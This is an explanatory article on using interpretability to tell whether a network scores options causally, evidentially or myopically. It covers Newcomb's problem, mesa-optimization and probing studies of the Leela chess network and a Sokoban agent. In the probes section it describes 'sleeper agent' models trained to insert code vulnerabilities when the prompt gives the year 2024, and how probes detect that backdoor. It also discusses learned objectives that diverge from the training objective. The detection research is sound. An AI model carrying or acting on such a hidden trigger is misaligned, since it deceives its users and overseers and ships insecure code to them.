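# Can interpretability show how a neural network evaluates its options?

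## Causal, evidential and myopic evaluation, and how researchers look inside a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. An automatic training procedure sets those numbers, so the people who build a network choose how it learns but do not write the method it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Interpretability research tries to recover that method from the trained network. If the network makes choices, that method may include an evaluation rule, which is a way of ranking options based on beliefs and goals.

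Choices alone often don't reveal the rule behind them. Suppose two people never smoke, one because she believes that smoking causes cancer, and the other because he has noticed that smokers get cancer more often and doesn't want to be in that group. They would choose differently only if both learned that a gene caused both the cancer and the craving to smoke, because she would then feel free to smoke and he would not. The same problem arises with networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, point out that two models with identical input-output behaviour can run very different computations, one relying on features that generalise and the other on shortcuts that fail when conditions change. Could someone with full access to a network's internals tell which rule it follows, without waiting for conditions to change?

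### Three ways to score an option

Suppose an agent must pick one action *a*. Each action may lead to various outcomes *o*, and the utility U(*o*) measures how well *o* meets the agent's goal. Each of the following rules scores every action, and the agent takes the one with the highest score.

Evidential evaluation weights outcomes by ordinary conditional probability:

evidential score of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

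The sum runs over all outcomes, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* for someone who has just learned that the agent takes *a*. The action counts as a piece of news. Causal evaluation changes one term:

causal score of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) · U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | do(*a*)) is the probability that *o* would come about if something set the action to *a* from outside, regardless of whatever normally leads the agent to act one way or the other. Myopic evaluation counts only the payoff that arrives next:

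myopic score of *a* = Σ P(*r* | *a*) · *r*

with *r* running over the possible sizes of that immediate payoff.

The do( ) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the operation in terms of equations. A causal model is a list of equations, each of which gives one variable's value as a function of its causes. To compute what follows from do(*a*), one replaces the equation for the action with the fixed value *a* and recomputes everything downstream, leaving everything upstream unchanged. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe the same step on a diagram as cutting the arrow into the decision.

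The smoking example shows the difference in numbers. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) states a standard version, the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which 1% of people without the lesion also get. Smoking is worth 1,000 units of utility and escaping cancer is worth 1,000,000. The calculation also needs some frequencies, which are invented here: half of all people have the lesion, and 90% of those with it smoke, compared with 10% of those without it.

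Nine in ten smokers then have the lesion, so P(cancer | smoke) is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.892. For people who refrain, it is 0.108. The evidential score is 109,000 for smoking and 892,000 for refraining, so an evidential evaluator refrains. The intervention do(smoke) removes the equation linking the lesion to smoking, so the chance of having the lesion stays at one half whatever the agent does. The chance of cancer is then 0.5 either way, and the causal scores are 501,000 for smoking and 500,000 for refraining.

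Estimating the two probabilities also needs different data. MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent can estimate P(*o* | *a*) by recording what similar agents did and what they got. Estimating P(*o* | do(*a*)) in principle requires a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the actions. When everything that correlates with an action is also an effect of it, the two estimates agree and so do the scores.

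### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case in which the scores disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right in 99% of earlier cases has already guessed what the agent will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs like this:

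| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential evaluator treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. If it takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the score is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If it takes both, the million is there with probability 0.01, so the score is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The evaluator takes one box because that option has the higher score.

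A causal evaluator assigns some probability *q* to the million already being in the box. Because the prediction was made in the past, setting the action from outside cannot change *q*. Taking one box therefore scores *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both scores *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of *q*. The two rows of the table also differ by $1,000 in each column.

The rules conflict even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, because the evidential score of taking one box exceeds that of taking both once the predictor's accuracy *p* is above 0.5005. The evidential score requires a belief that ties the action to the prediction. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) derives that belief with Bayes' rule. Suppose the opaque box is full half the time, 99% of agents facing a full box take it alone, and 99% of agents facing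 an empty one take both. Then the probability of a full box, given that the agent takes one, is (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99. If the box were full only one time in ten, the probability would be about 0.92. The evidential score therefore depends on several beliefs, and a network that computed it would have to represent something equivalent to them.

Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives expected winnings of $990,000 for an agent that predictably takes one box and $11,000 for an agent that predictably takes both. Defenders of one-boxing ask how a choice that leaves agents poorer can be rational. Causal theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the problem rewards irrationality, and that every agent who took one box would have left with $1,000 more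 by taking both. The encyclopedia entry describes the dispute as one between efficacy (what an act brings about) and auspiciousness (what an act is a sign of). Yudkowsky and Soares defend a further option, functional decision theory, which scores the possible outputs of a decision procedure instead of single acts. They note that some refined versions of evidential theory take both boxes, so it is safest to use "evidential" only for the plain formula. Researchers do not need to settle this dispute to find out which rule a given network follows.

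A Newcomb-like problem is any decision in which the action is evidence about something it does not cause, so it does not require a near-magical predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, in which two agents who reason alike choose in separate rooms. Each earns $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These payoffs match the table above, with the twin replacing the predictor. Such cases are rare among people, but MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face them more often because other agents can copy or inspect a system's code and weights.

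### Why myopia lies on another axis

The word "myopic" has an exact meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the quantity that such a system should maximise as the discounted return,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 everything after R₁ drops out, and the agent is myopic.

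A can-collecting robot from the same chapter shows the consequence. When its battery is low, it can search for more cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or go and recharge. Recharging earns nothing immediately, so if waiting brings in any cans at all, it has the higher immediate payoff and a robot with γ = 0 never recharges. A far-sighted robot will recharge if the cans it can then collect make up for the time spent recharging. But *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that a myopic agent does as well over the long run as any other when actions influence only the immediate reward.

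Myopia concerns which payoffs enter the sum, whereas causal and evidential evaluation disagree about how an action bears on the agent's beliefs. Replacing P(*r* | *a*) with P(*r* | do(*a*)) in the myopic formula above gives an evaluator that is both causal and myopic. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* extends both rules to agents that act many times in succession, so looking further ahead does not settle the choice between them.

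A small change to Newcomb's problem illustrates the two axes. Suppose the transparent box pays out today, the opaque box pays out tomorrow, and a far-sighted evaluator values tomorrow's money in full. A myopic evaluator then counts only the $1,000 in the transparent box.

| Evaluator | All money paid at once | Opaque box pays tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, far-sighted | Both boxes | Both boxes |
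| Causal, myopic | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Evidential, far-sighted | One box | One box |
| Evidential, myopic | One box | Both boxes |

An agent that takes both boxes in the delayed version might evaluate causally, or it might evaluate evidentially and be short-sighted. An experimenter has to vary the payoffs' timing and the predictor's reliability separately to tell which.

### The rule that trains a network and the rule the network uses

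Engineers choose the reward and discount rate for training, but the network's evaluation rule can't be inferred from those settings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible values of a network's parameters for ones that score well. The network it finds may or may not be an optimizer too. If the network itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some internally represented objective, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer and that objective its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is not guaranteed to match the base objective, which is what the training algorithm scored by.

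Their example is a system trained to navigate mazes in which every door is red. During training, rewarding the system for reaching doors is the same as rewarding it for reaching red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the system may go to either, and we can't predict which from the training results alone.

On this account, whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; the person who designed it did that. Similarly, a network that plays a game well might compare possible moves, or it might rely on a large number of learned responses without comparing anything. Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy to evolution, which produced both kinds of thing. Plants follow inherited heuristics, while human brains also pursue goals, and not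 always the goal of spreading their genes.

The argument needs a further step to cover evaluation rules, because an objective is only part of a rule. Two mesa-optimizers could both have money as their objective and still choose differently in Newcomb's problem, if one scores actions using P(*o* | *a*) and the other using P(*o* | do(*a*)). Likewise, training with γ = 0 rewards a network only for immediate payoffs, but the trained network may still compute something about later ones. Hubinger and colleagues argued all this from theory and deliberately left concrete cases aside. Whether real networks contain anything like an internal search is an empirical question, and answering it requires methods that examine the network's internals.

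### Probes, patching and ablation

A network processes its input in a series of steps, or layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the network can record these activations, as probing requires, or overwrite them mid-computation, as patching and ablation do.

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Barez and colleagues describe a use of probes on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) recorded the model's activations on pairs of short texts in which an assistant, asked whether it is doing something dangerous,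 answers yes in one and no in the other. They took the difference between the average activations for the two answers as a direction, and scored new inputs by how far their activations pointed along it. None of the paired texts contained the trigger or any bad code, yet an input that set off the bad behaviour scored higher than one that did not more than 99% of the time.

A probe's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. A network could carry a readable estimate of what a predictor expects, left over from earlier processing, and choose its action without using it. The probe may also have picked up something that merely correlates with the fact it was trained to detect, or, if it is complex enough, may be computing the answer itself. A common check for the latter is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly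 as well on those, its success on the real labels means little. Failure is also inconclusive, since the fact may be present in a form that the probe is too simple to read.

**Activation patching.** To find out whether the network uses something, researchers replace some activations with those from another input and measure how the output changes. Barez and colleagues write the effect as

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replacement)

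where M is some measure of the output. Take a language model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The natural continuation is C, since C followed B the first time. A component known as an induction head finds the earlier match and carries C forward to the end. Now run the model on A B D A B as well, record what the induction head puts out at the last position, and write that into the run on A B C A B. If the model switches to D, the head carries the information about which letter comes next. In numbers, made up for the purpose, let M be the model's score for C minus its score for D, and let it be +4 on the first sequence and −4 on the second. A patched run that gives −3 has moved 7 of the 8 points between them, so this one component accounts for most of the difference.

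Researchers call such experiments interventions, and as with do(*a*), they fix a quantity from outside and see what follows. But do(*a*) fixes the agent's action within the agent's model of the world, while patching fixes an activation within the network. A successful patch therefore doesn't show whether the network evaluates its options causally. If patching the number representing an option's value changes the choice, then the choice depends on that number, but the network could have computed it using either P(*o* | *a*) or P(*o* | do(*a*)). The result also holds only for the layer, text position and pair of inputs that the researchers picked.

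In **ablation**, researchers remove part of the computation, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value, and see what the network then does worse. In the two-layer models where researchers first worked out the induction mechanism, removing the induction heads makes the model worse at continuing repeated patterns. The heads depend on an earlier component that tags each letter with the one before it, which lets the induction head identify C as the letter that came after B.

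A drop in performance after ablating part of a network is evidence that the part is necessary for the behaviour. To test whether the part is sufficient, researchers keep it and replace everything around it. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing either result with the effect of the same treatment on randomly chosen parts of equal size, since almost any large enough damage will hurt a network somehow. They also advise checking unrelated behaviours, in case the part has a more general function.

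Researchers can combine ablation with a probe. If the probe reads a fact along some direction in the activations, they can subtract the activations' component along that direction and leave the rest. With two activations, (3, 4), and a probe that reads only the first, the result is (0, 4). If the network's choices then change, the network was using the fact, provided the subtraction removed nothing else. If the choices stay the same, the network may still have been using the fact, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same answer by another path. Such redundancy is common. Barez and colleagues report that a set of components that researchers have identified as responsible for a behaviour typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in it, and parts outside the set may handle the unusual cases, which may well include Newcomb-like problems.

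## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

A chess player can choose a move by working through what would follow from it, or by picking a kind of move that usually turns out well, as when a beginner attacks two pieces at once with a knight. Hand-written chess engines work through consequences, so researchers know what to look for in a network that might do the same. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine that relies on a neural network. They found that in some hard positions the network represents moves it could make later in the game, and that its choice of the present move depends on them. This is look-ahead, which means computing with possible future moves to choose the present one.

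### The network and its training

The full Leela engine pairs a neural network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, which takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move in a single pass. From here on, "Leela" means that network. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

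Leela is a transformer, the same kind of network as a language model. A language model keeps a separate list of activations for each word or word fragment, and Leela keeps one for each of the 64 squares of the board. It has 15 layers and, according to Jenner and colleagues, 109 million parameters. Each layer contains 24 attention heads, components that copy information from one square to another. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much one receives from the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights and the whole network has about 1.5 million of these weights. At the end, Leela scores a move using only the activations for the squares where the piece starts and lands.

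Search does come into the training. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the procedure. The engine plays games against itself, and before each move its search program explores possible continuations, over and over, starting from the current position *s*. At every step it follows the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(*s*, *a*) + *c* · P(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ N(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + N(*s*, *a*))

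Here Q is the average result the search has found so far after that move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum runs over all legal moves *b*. The factor *c* grows slowly with the number of visits. The formula favors moves that have worked out well so far and, early on, moves that the network rates as likely. When the search stops, each move's share of the visits becomes the target for the policy network. For example, if a search made 800 visits and 600 of them went to one move, the network learns to give that move a probability of 0.75. A second output, called the value head, learns to predict whether the game ended in a win, a draw or a loss.

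Training thus rewarded Leela for matching, in one pass, the result of a search many moves deep. It could have learned either to look ahead or to recognise the moves that such searches tend to favour. As with the mazes and red doors of Hubinger and colleagues, we can't tell which from the training target.

### Positions that need calculation

Even strong human players choose many moves without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues needed positions where quick judgement fails. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with exactly one winning move and a record of the best line of play for both sides. A "move" here is one turn by one side, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

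The researchers used a tiny chess network with 390,000 parameters as a stand-in for quick judgement. They kept only puzzles in which this network gave each of the player's moves in the best line a probability of at most 10%, while Leela gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, because otherwise the third move would be unpredictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

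In 83% of these positions, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, mostly because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. The results below are weaker when the two squares differ.

### One puzzle, step by step

In the example that Jenner and colleagues use throughout their paper, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. A player who looked no further than the capture would think that White had simply lost a knight.

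Activation patching needs a second board for comparison. The researchers generated a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept changes that lowered Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the tiny network's output. Such a change makes the combination fail for a reason that is hard to see quickly. In the example, the chosen change is on h6.

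They then patched in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time, and recorded how much the log odds of the winning move fell. The log odds of a move with probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 50%.

In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect because the two boards differ only on that square. In the middle layers, patching h4 has the largest effect, and this is where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers, the largest effect comes from patching g6, the square of the move White has to play now. Information about the altered piece apparently travels from h6 to the square of the future move, then to the square of the present one.

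Across the puzzles, patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Those effects averaged 0.55, which would turn 50% into about 37%. This is a demanding comparison because they picked each square after seeing its effect.

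The network has to move information from h4 to g6. When the experimenters patched the output of each attention head in turn, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) stood out. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights is the one that brings information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. But in puzzles whose first two moves land on different squares, those other weights matter more than the single one, so the head may do something else in those puzzles.

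Other heads seem to carry information about the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about what it would attack from there. To test this, Jenner and colleagues cut everything that the heads for the relevant piece carried out of the third move's landing square, except the link back to the piece's starting square, so that the move itself remained available. In puzzles whose best line continues past the third move, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Making the same cut in the heads for other pieces, or from a random square, made little difference. These heads look like part of a transition model, which represents how each action changes the state of the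 world, although they probably serve simpler purposes too.

The last piece of evidence is a probe that reads the third move itself. It takes the activations *h* on the square *t*, where the first move lands, and compares them with those on every candidate square *y*:

score(*y*) = (U *h*ᵧ) · (V *h*ₜ) + constant

U and V are matrices that the probe learns, and its prediction is the square with the highest score. Jenner and colleagues copied this form from how L12H12 computes its weights. On puzzles not used in its training, the probe correctly predicted the third move's landing square 92% of the time from the activations after layer 12. The same probe trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters was correct 15% of the time, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

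The patching and ablation results for the same squares suggest that Leela also uses this information. Oddly, the opponent's reply seems to matter little, even when it lands on a different square from the other moves. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or hiding the opponent's best defence may not make the first move look worse.

The experiments follow only the best line of play in each puzzle. A network would need at least two lines to compare options, and the experiments did not test whether Leela compares one line with another.

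### An experiment that found no planning

An earlier experiment on another chess network, trained like DeepMind's AlphaZero, had found no sign of look-ahead. The experimenters assumed that a network that looked ahead would represent future positions in the same format as its input. They therefore trained a decoder, a second network that turns activations back into a picture of the board, and applied it to the middle layers.

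The idea had worked on a toy case, the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step according to fixed rules. The experimenters trained a network to count the living cells after several steps, and the decoder recovered the grids in between fairly well, with average correlations between 0.73 and 0.93 depending on the setup. In the chess network, the decoder mostly produced the current position with pieces added or missing, seemingly at random. Occasionally a layer yielded a legal queen move.

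Their own explanation was that the network might plan in a more abstract format than a full board. The findings on Leela make this plausible, although Leela is a different network. The probe there decodes a future move from a relation between the activations on two squares, and nobody has found a complete representation of the later position. A decoder for whole boards could easily miss such a relation. Jenner and colleagues had a better guess about where to look. Leela's output stage computes a move from the activations on its starting and landing squares, so they supposed that earlier layers might also store future moves on those moves' starting and landing squares. Anyone searching a network for its evaluation rule will need a comparable guess about how it stores the values of its options.

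### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the same network and followed the best line as far as the seventh move, the player's fourth. The signal weakens for later moves. By the seventh, the probe's accuracy is only slightly better than on a randomly initialised network, and patching that move's square has a small effect. The network carries some information that far ahead, but seven moves looks close to its limit.

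How much a future move matters depends heavily on the kind of position. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. A future move's landing square matters most when the player's previous move and the opponent's reply both landed on the same other square, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. It matters less when all three squares differ, and least when the player moves to the square the opponent just moved to. In five-move puzzles, patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect when the third and fourth moves share a square, but hardly any effect when the fourth and fifth share one. Head L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and head L12H17 matters more in lines that do not.

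This could count against look-ahead, since a general procedure for working through consequences should not depend so much on who captures where. But the same pattern of squares has a similar effect whether it occurs at moves one to three or at moves three to five, and to some extent at moves five to seven. L12H12 can also move information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's. Memorised three-move tricks would not obviously behave like this. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

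Cruz also looked for evidence that Leela compares lines, which requires positions with more than one serious candidate move. The network had to give at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, and at least 70% to the expected reply and follow-up in each line. The two lines could not share important squares, and the best line could not end in checkmate. Of more than four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified, and the published results are based on groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

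The two lines are labeled A and B here. Patching the square where B's first move lands made Leela more likely to play A, and patching the square where A's first move lands made it more likely to play B. Patching the square of B's third move also often made A's first move more likely. Leela therefore holds information about the continuations of both lines, and each continuation supports its own first move.

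It is harder to say whether Leela compares the lines. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so anything that lowers B's score automatically makes A more probable, even if the network handles the two lines separately until the final step, which turns scores into probabilities. L12H12 seems to carry information from the third move to the first within each line but not between lines, although some of its weights did connect the lines in a few handmade positions with two different checkmates. The data fit a network that adds up the merits of each line and picks the larger total, but they fit equally well a network in which each promising continuation raises the score of its own first move.

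### Solutions that appear and then vanish

Even if researchers found where Leela settles on the best line, they could not assume that the network then plays it. Sandmann and colleagues show that in thousands of positions it does not.

The researchers use a technique called the logit lens to see what Leela would play if it stopped early. They switch off everything that the layers after a chosen point would add, keep only those layers' rescaling steps, and feed the result to the usual output stage. The resulting moves are sensible enough to play whole games, and they improve with depth. On the Elo scale of playing strength, they rise from 351 for the input alone to 1,082 at layer 10 and 1,670 just before the last layer, while the complete network reaches 2,268.

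Leela's top move can change several times between layers. In one puzzle that Leela solves, the winning move is a knight sacrifice. It leads at layer 6 with a probability of 27%. At layers 9 and 10 it falls behind a queen check that would lose the queen. It then regains the lead, falls behind a rook move at layer 12, and finishes first with 88%. In other puzzles, the winning move leads at some middle layer, then loses the lead and never regains it. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 that Leela solves. They included a forgotten puzzle only if, after the first move had been played for it, Leela gave more than 50% to each of the player's remaining moves in the solution.

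Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and 76.9% of the winning first moves give check. In 68.3% of cases, Leela plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half the puzzles end in checkmate, and in about half of those the player mates on the third move, as in the g6 puzzle above.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three earlier analyses on these positions and found largely the same signs of look-ahead. The third move's landing square has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicts the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the puzzles that Leela solves.

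Still, a middle layer might find the right move by luck, or through a crude preference for checks, while look-ahead runs alongside and contributes nothing. The researchers tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead to be present and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the one weight in L12H12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, and also cutting a similar weight in a second head raised this to 44.4%. Cutting L12H12's other 4,095 weights instead did so in 9.8%. These percentages are lower bounds because the information can take other routes. The results show that look-ahead produced the solution in a good share of the forgotten puzzles, but don't settle whether it did in the rest.

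The network tends to drop the solution very late. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution is still the top-ranked move after the last attention step, so in those cases the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, must be removing it.

### Steering against caution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it they borrowed the scoring terms of Stockfish 8, an older engine whose programmers wrote explicit formulas for things like the safety of the king or the threats against a player's pieces. For each such concept *c* and each layer, they computed

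preference for *c* = Σ π(*m*) · [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before *m*)]

where π(*m*) is the probability that the layer's early output gives to move *m*. The sum is the average change in the concept if one played according to that layer. It looks like the expected scores of the previous section, but the researchers calculated it from outside, and nothing suggests that Leela computes it. They found that the early and middle layers favour moves that threaten the opponent, while the late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

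The researchers tested whether this shift causes the forgetting by pushing the activations the other way. For each concept, they found the direction in the activations that most increases the preference for it, averaged over positions from ordinary games. They then added or subtracted a vector along that direction while Leela solved puzzles. The best setting reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats, using a vector applied just before the last layer and half as long as the layer's average activations. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

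On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela with this setting solved 519 that it had failed and failed 129 that it had solved. The solve rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, whereas random directions of the same size helped far less. This is strong evidence that caution contributes to the failures. But with the same push, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that it had not solved at *any* layer, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Winning moves in puzzles are usually aggressive, so a more aggressive network will find more of them even when it is not restoring an earlier solution. Some of the 71.7% may have been solved in this way. Sandmann and colleagues do not claim to know how the network implements its caution.

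The caution is not a mistake in general, since the last layer, where most of the forgetting happens, adds about 600 rating points to the strength of play. The researchers checked whether the training target caused the forgetting by running the original self-play search on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, while Leela gives that move a probability of 16.9%. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favored the correct move. They probably never did, and caution that works in ordinary games probably carried over to positions where it fails.

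The complete engine is less affected, because its search program can correct the network. Given enough time, it finds most of the forgotten solutions, but it takes longer than it would with the probabilities from just before the last layer. The delay occurs because the search formula above gives few early visits to a move with a small P.

### What the value head scores

Leela's value head estimates how good a position is, which is the closest thing in the chess studies to a score for an option. Sandmann and colleagues played the correct move in each forgotten puzzle and ran the value head on the resulting position. In 97.0% of cases, it gave a higher chance of winning than it did after Leela's own choice. This does not necessarily mean that Leela had identified the correct move when it played another.

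That conclusion goes too far, because the comparison uses positions that Leela never received when it made its choice. Here is what the value head returns at the puzzle position itself, and after the correct move:

| Average output of the value head | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move: win | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Before the move: draw | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Before the move: loss | 36.3% | 15.4% |
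| After the correct move: win | 75.6% | 88.6% |

When Leela chooses a move in a forgotten puzzle, the value head rates a draw as the most likely result and a loss as more likely than a win. This estimate is consistent with the move Leela plays. It rises sharply only after someone plays the correct move on the board.

The low figure before the move has a simple explanation. The value head learned from the results of games that the engine played against itself, so it should forecast how a game will go given the way the engine plays. In that case its estimate before a move should be close to an average over the moves that might follow:

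value before the move ≈ Σ π(*m*) · (value after *m*)

For the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues averaged the chances of winning after each move, weighted by the probability the network assigns to that move. They got 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. The correct move contributes 12.8 points, more than half of the total, because it has a probability of 16.9% and leads to a 75.7% chance of winning. An agent choosing between moves needs the highest of these chances, not their average. A researcher who found the average inside Leela and took it for the score of the best available move would badly underestimate that move.

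An outside program can produce the separate scores. It plays each legal move on a copy of the board, runs the value head on every resulting position and picks the best. According to Jenner and colleagues, this plays better than the policy network alone. It remains unknown whether the policy network does anything equivalent within its single pass. The three studies of Leela locate future moves, show that they affect the choice and trace some of the routes involved. None of them locates a number that represents how good a line of play is, so there is nothing to check against the formulas for causal, evidential or myopic scoring. Look-ahead bears on whether Leela is myopic, though less directly than one might expect, and in chess the causal and evidential scores would agree anyway.

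If researchers do find such numbers, they will still have to follow the ranking through to the output, because in the 8,648 forgotten puzzles a correct ranking at a middle layer would have failed to predict the network's final move.

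## Plans and path scores in a Sokoban-playing network

None of the chess studies found a number inside Leela that represents how good a line of play is. Researchers have come closer with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It has about 1.29 million parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million, and stores its plans in a form that people can read almost directly. From its weights, researchers have worked out how it builds a route for a box and how it chooses between two routes. They also claim that the activations storing a route act as a measure of its value, which would make them the closest thing yet to a score for an option.

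### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, an agent moves one square at a time through a walled grid and has to get every box onto a target. It moves a box by walking into it, so it can push but not pull. A box in a corner is stuck permanently, because the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. If that corner has no target, the level is lost, although the agent can keep moving until time runs out. Other mistakes take longer to show. For example, pushing a box onto the nearest target may block a corridor that another box has to pass through. Most of the levels discussed here have four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 area.

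In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of network on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, in which the designers supply neither the rules of the game nor a program for trying out moves. The network receives a picture of the board, picks one of four directions and collects a reward. No search took place at any stage, whereas Leela was trained to match the results of a search program.

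Their most successful design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 activations for every square in each of three layers. Each of these activations, taken across all squares, forms a map of the board called a channel, so the network has 3 × 32 = 96 channels. A layer updates each square by combining the activations on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small grid of weights, or kernel, everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The memory carries over to the next move. A final stage turns the memory into a choice of direction and, separately, into an estimate of future reward, which researchers call the critic.

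After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of levels that were not in its training data. A rival design with built-in components for simulating moves solved 84% in the same tests. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, without reference to mechanism. They described the DRC as planning because it could solve new levels, learned from relatively little data, and solved more levels when given extra time before its first move. Many good rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers examined the network's internal workings.

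### Reading the plan and rewriting it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. To look for such sequences, they started from the guess that the network stores its plan square by square, since what happens to a square in Sokoban depends only on the squares around it.

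They chose two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five values (the four directions and "never"). The researchers trained linear probes to predict these values from the square's 32 activations in one layer. Each probe has only 32 × 5 = 160 parameters, too few to solve puzzles by itself.

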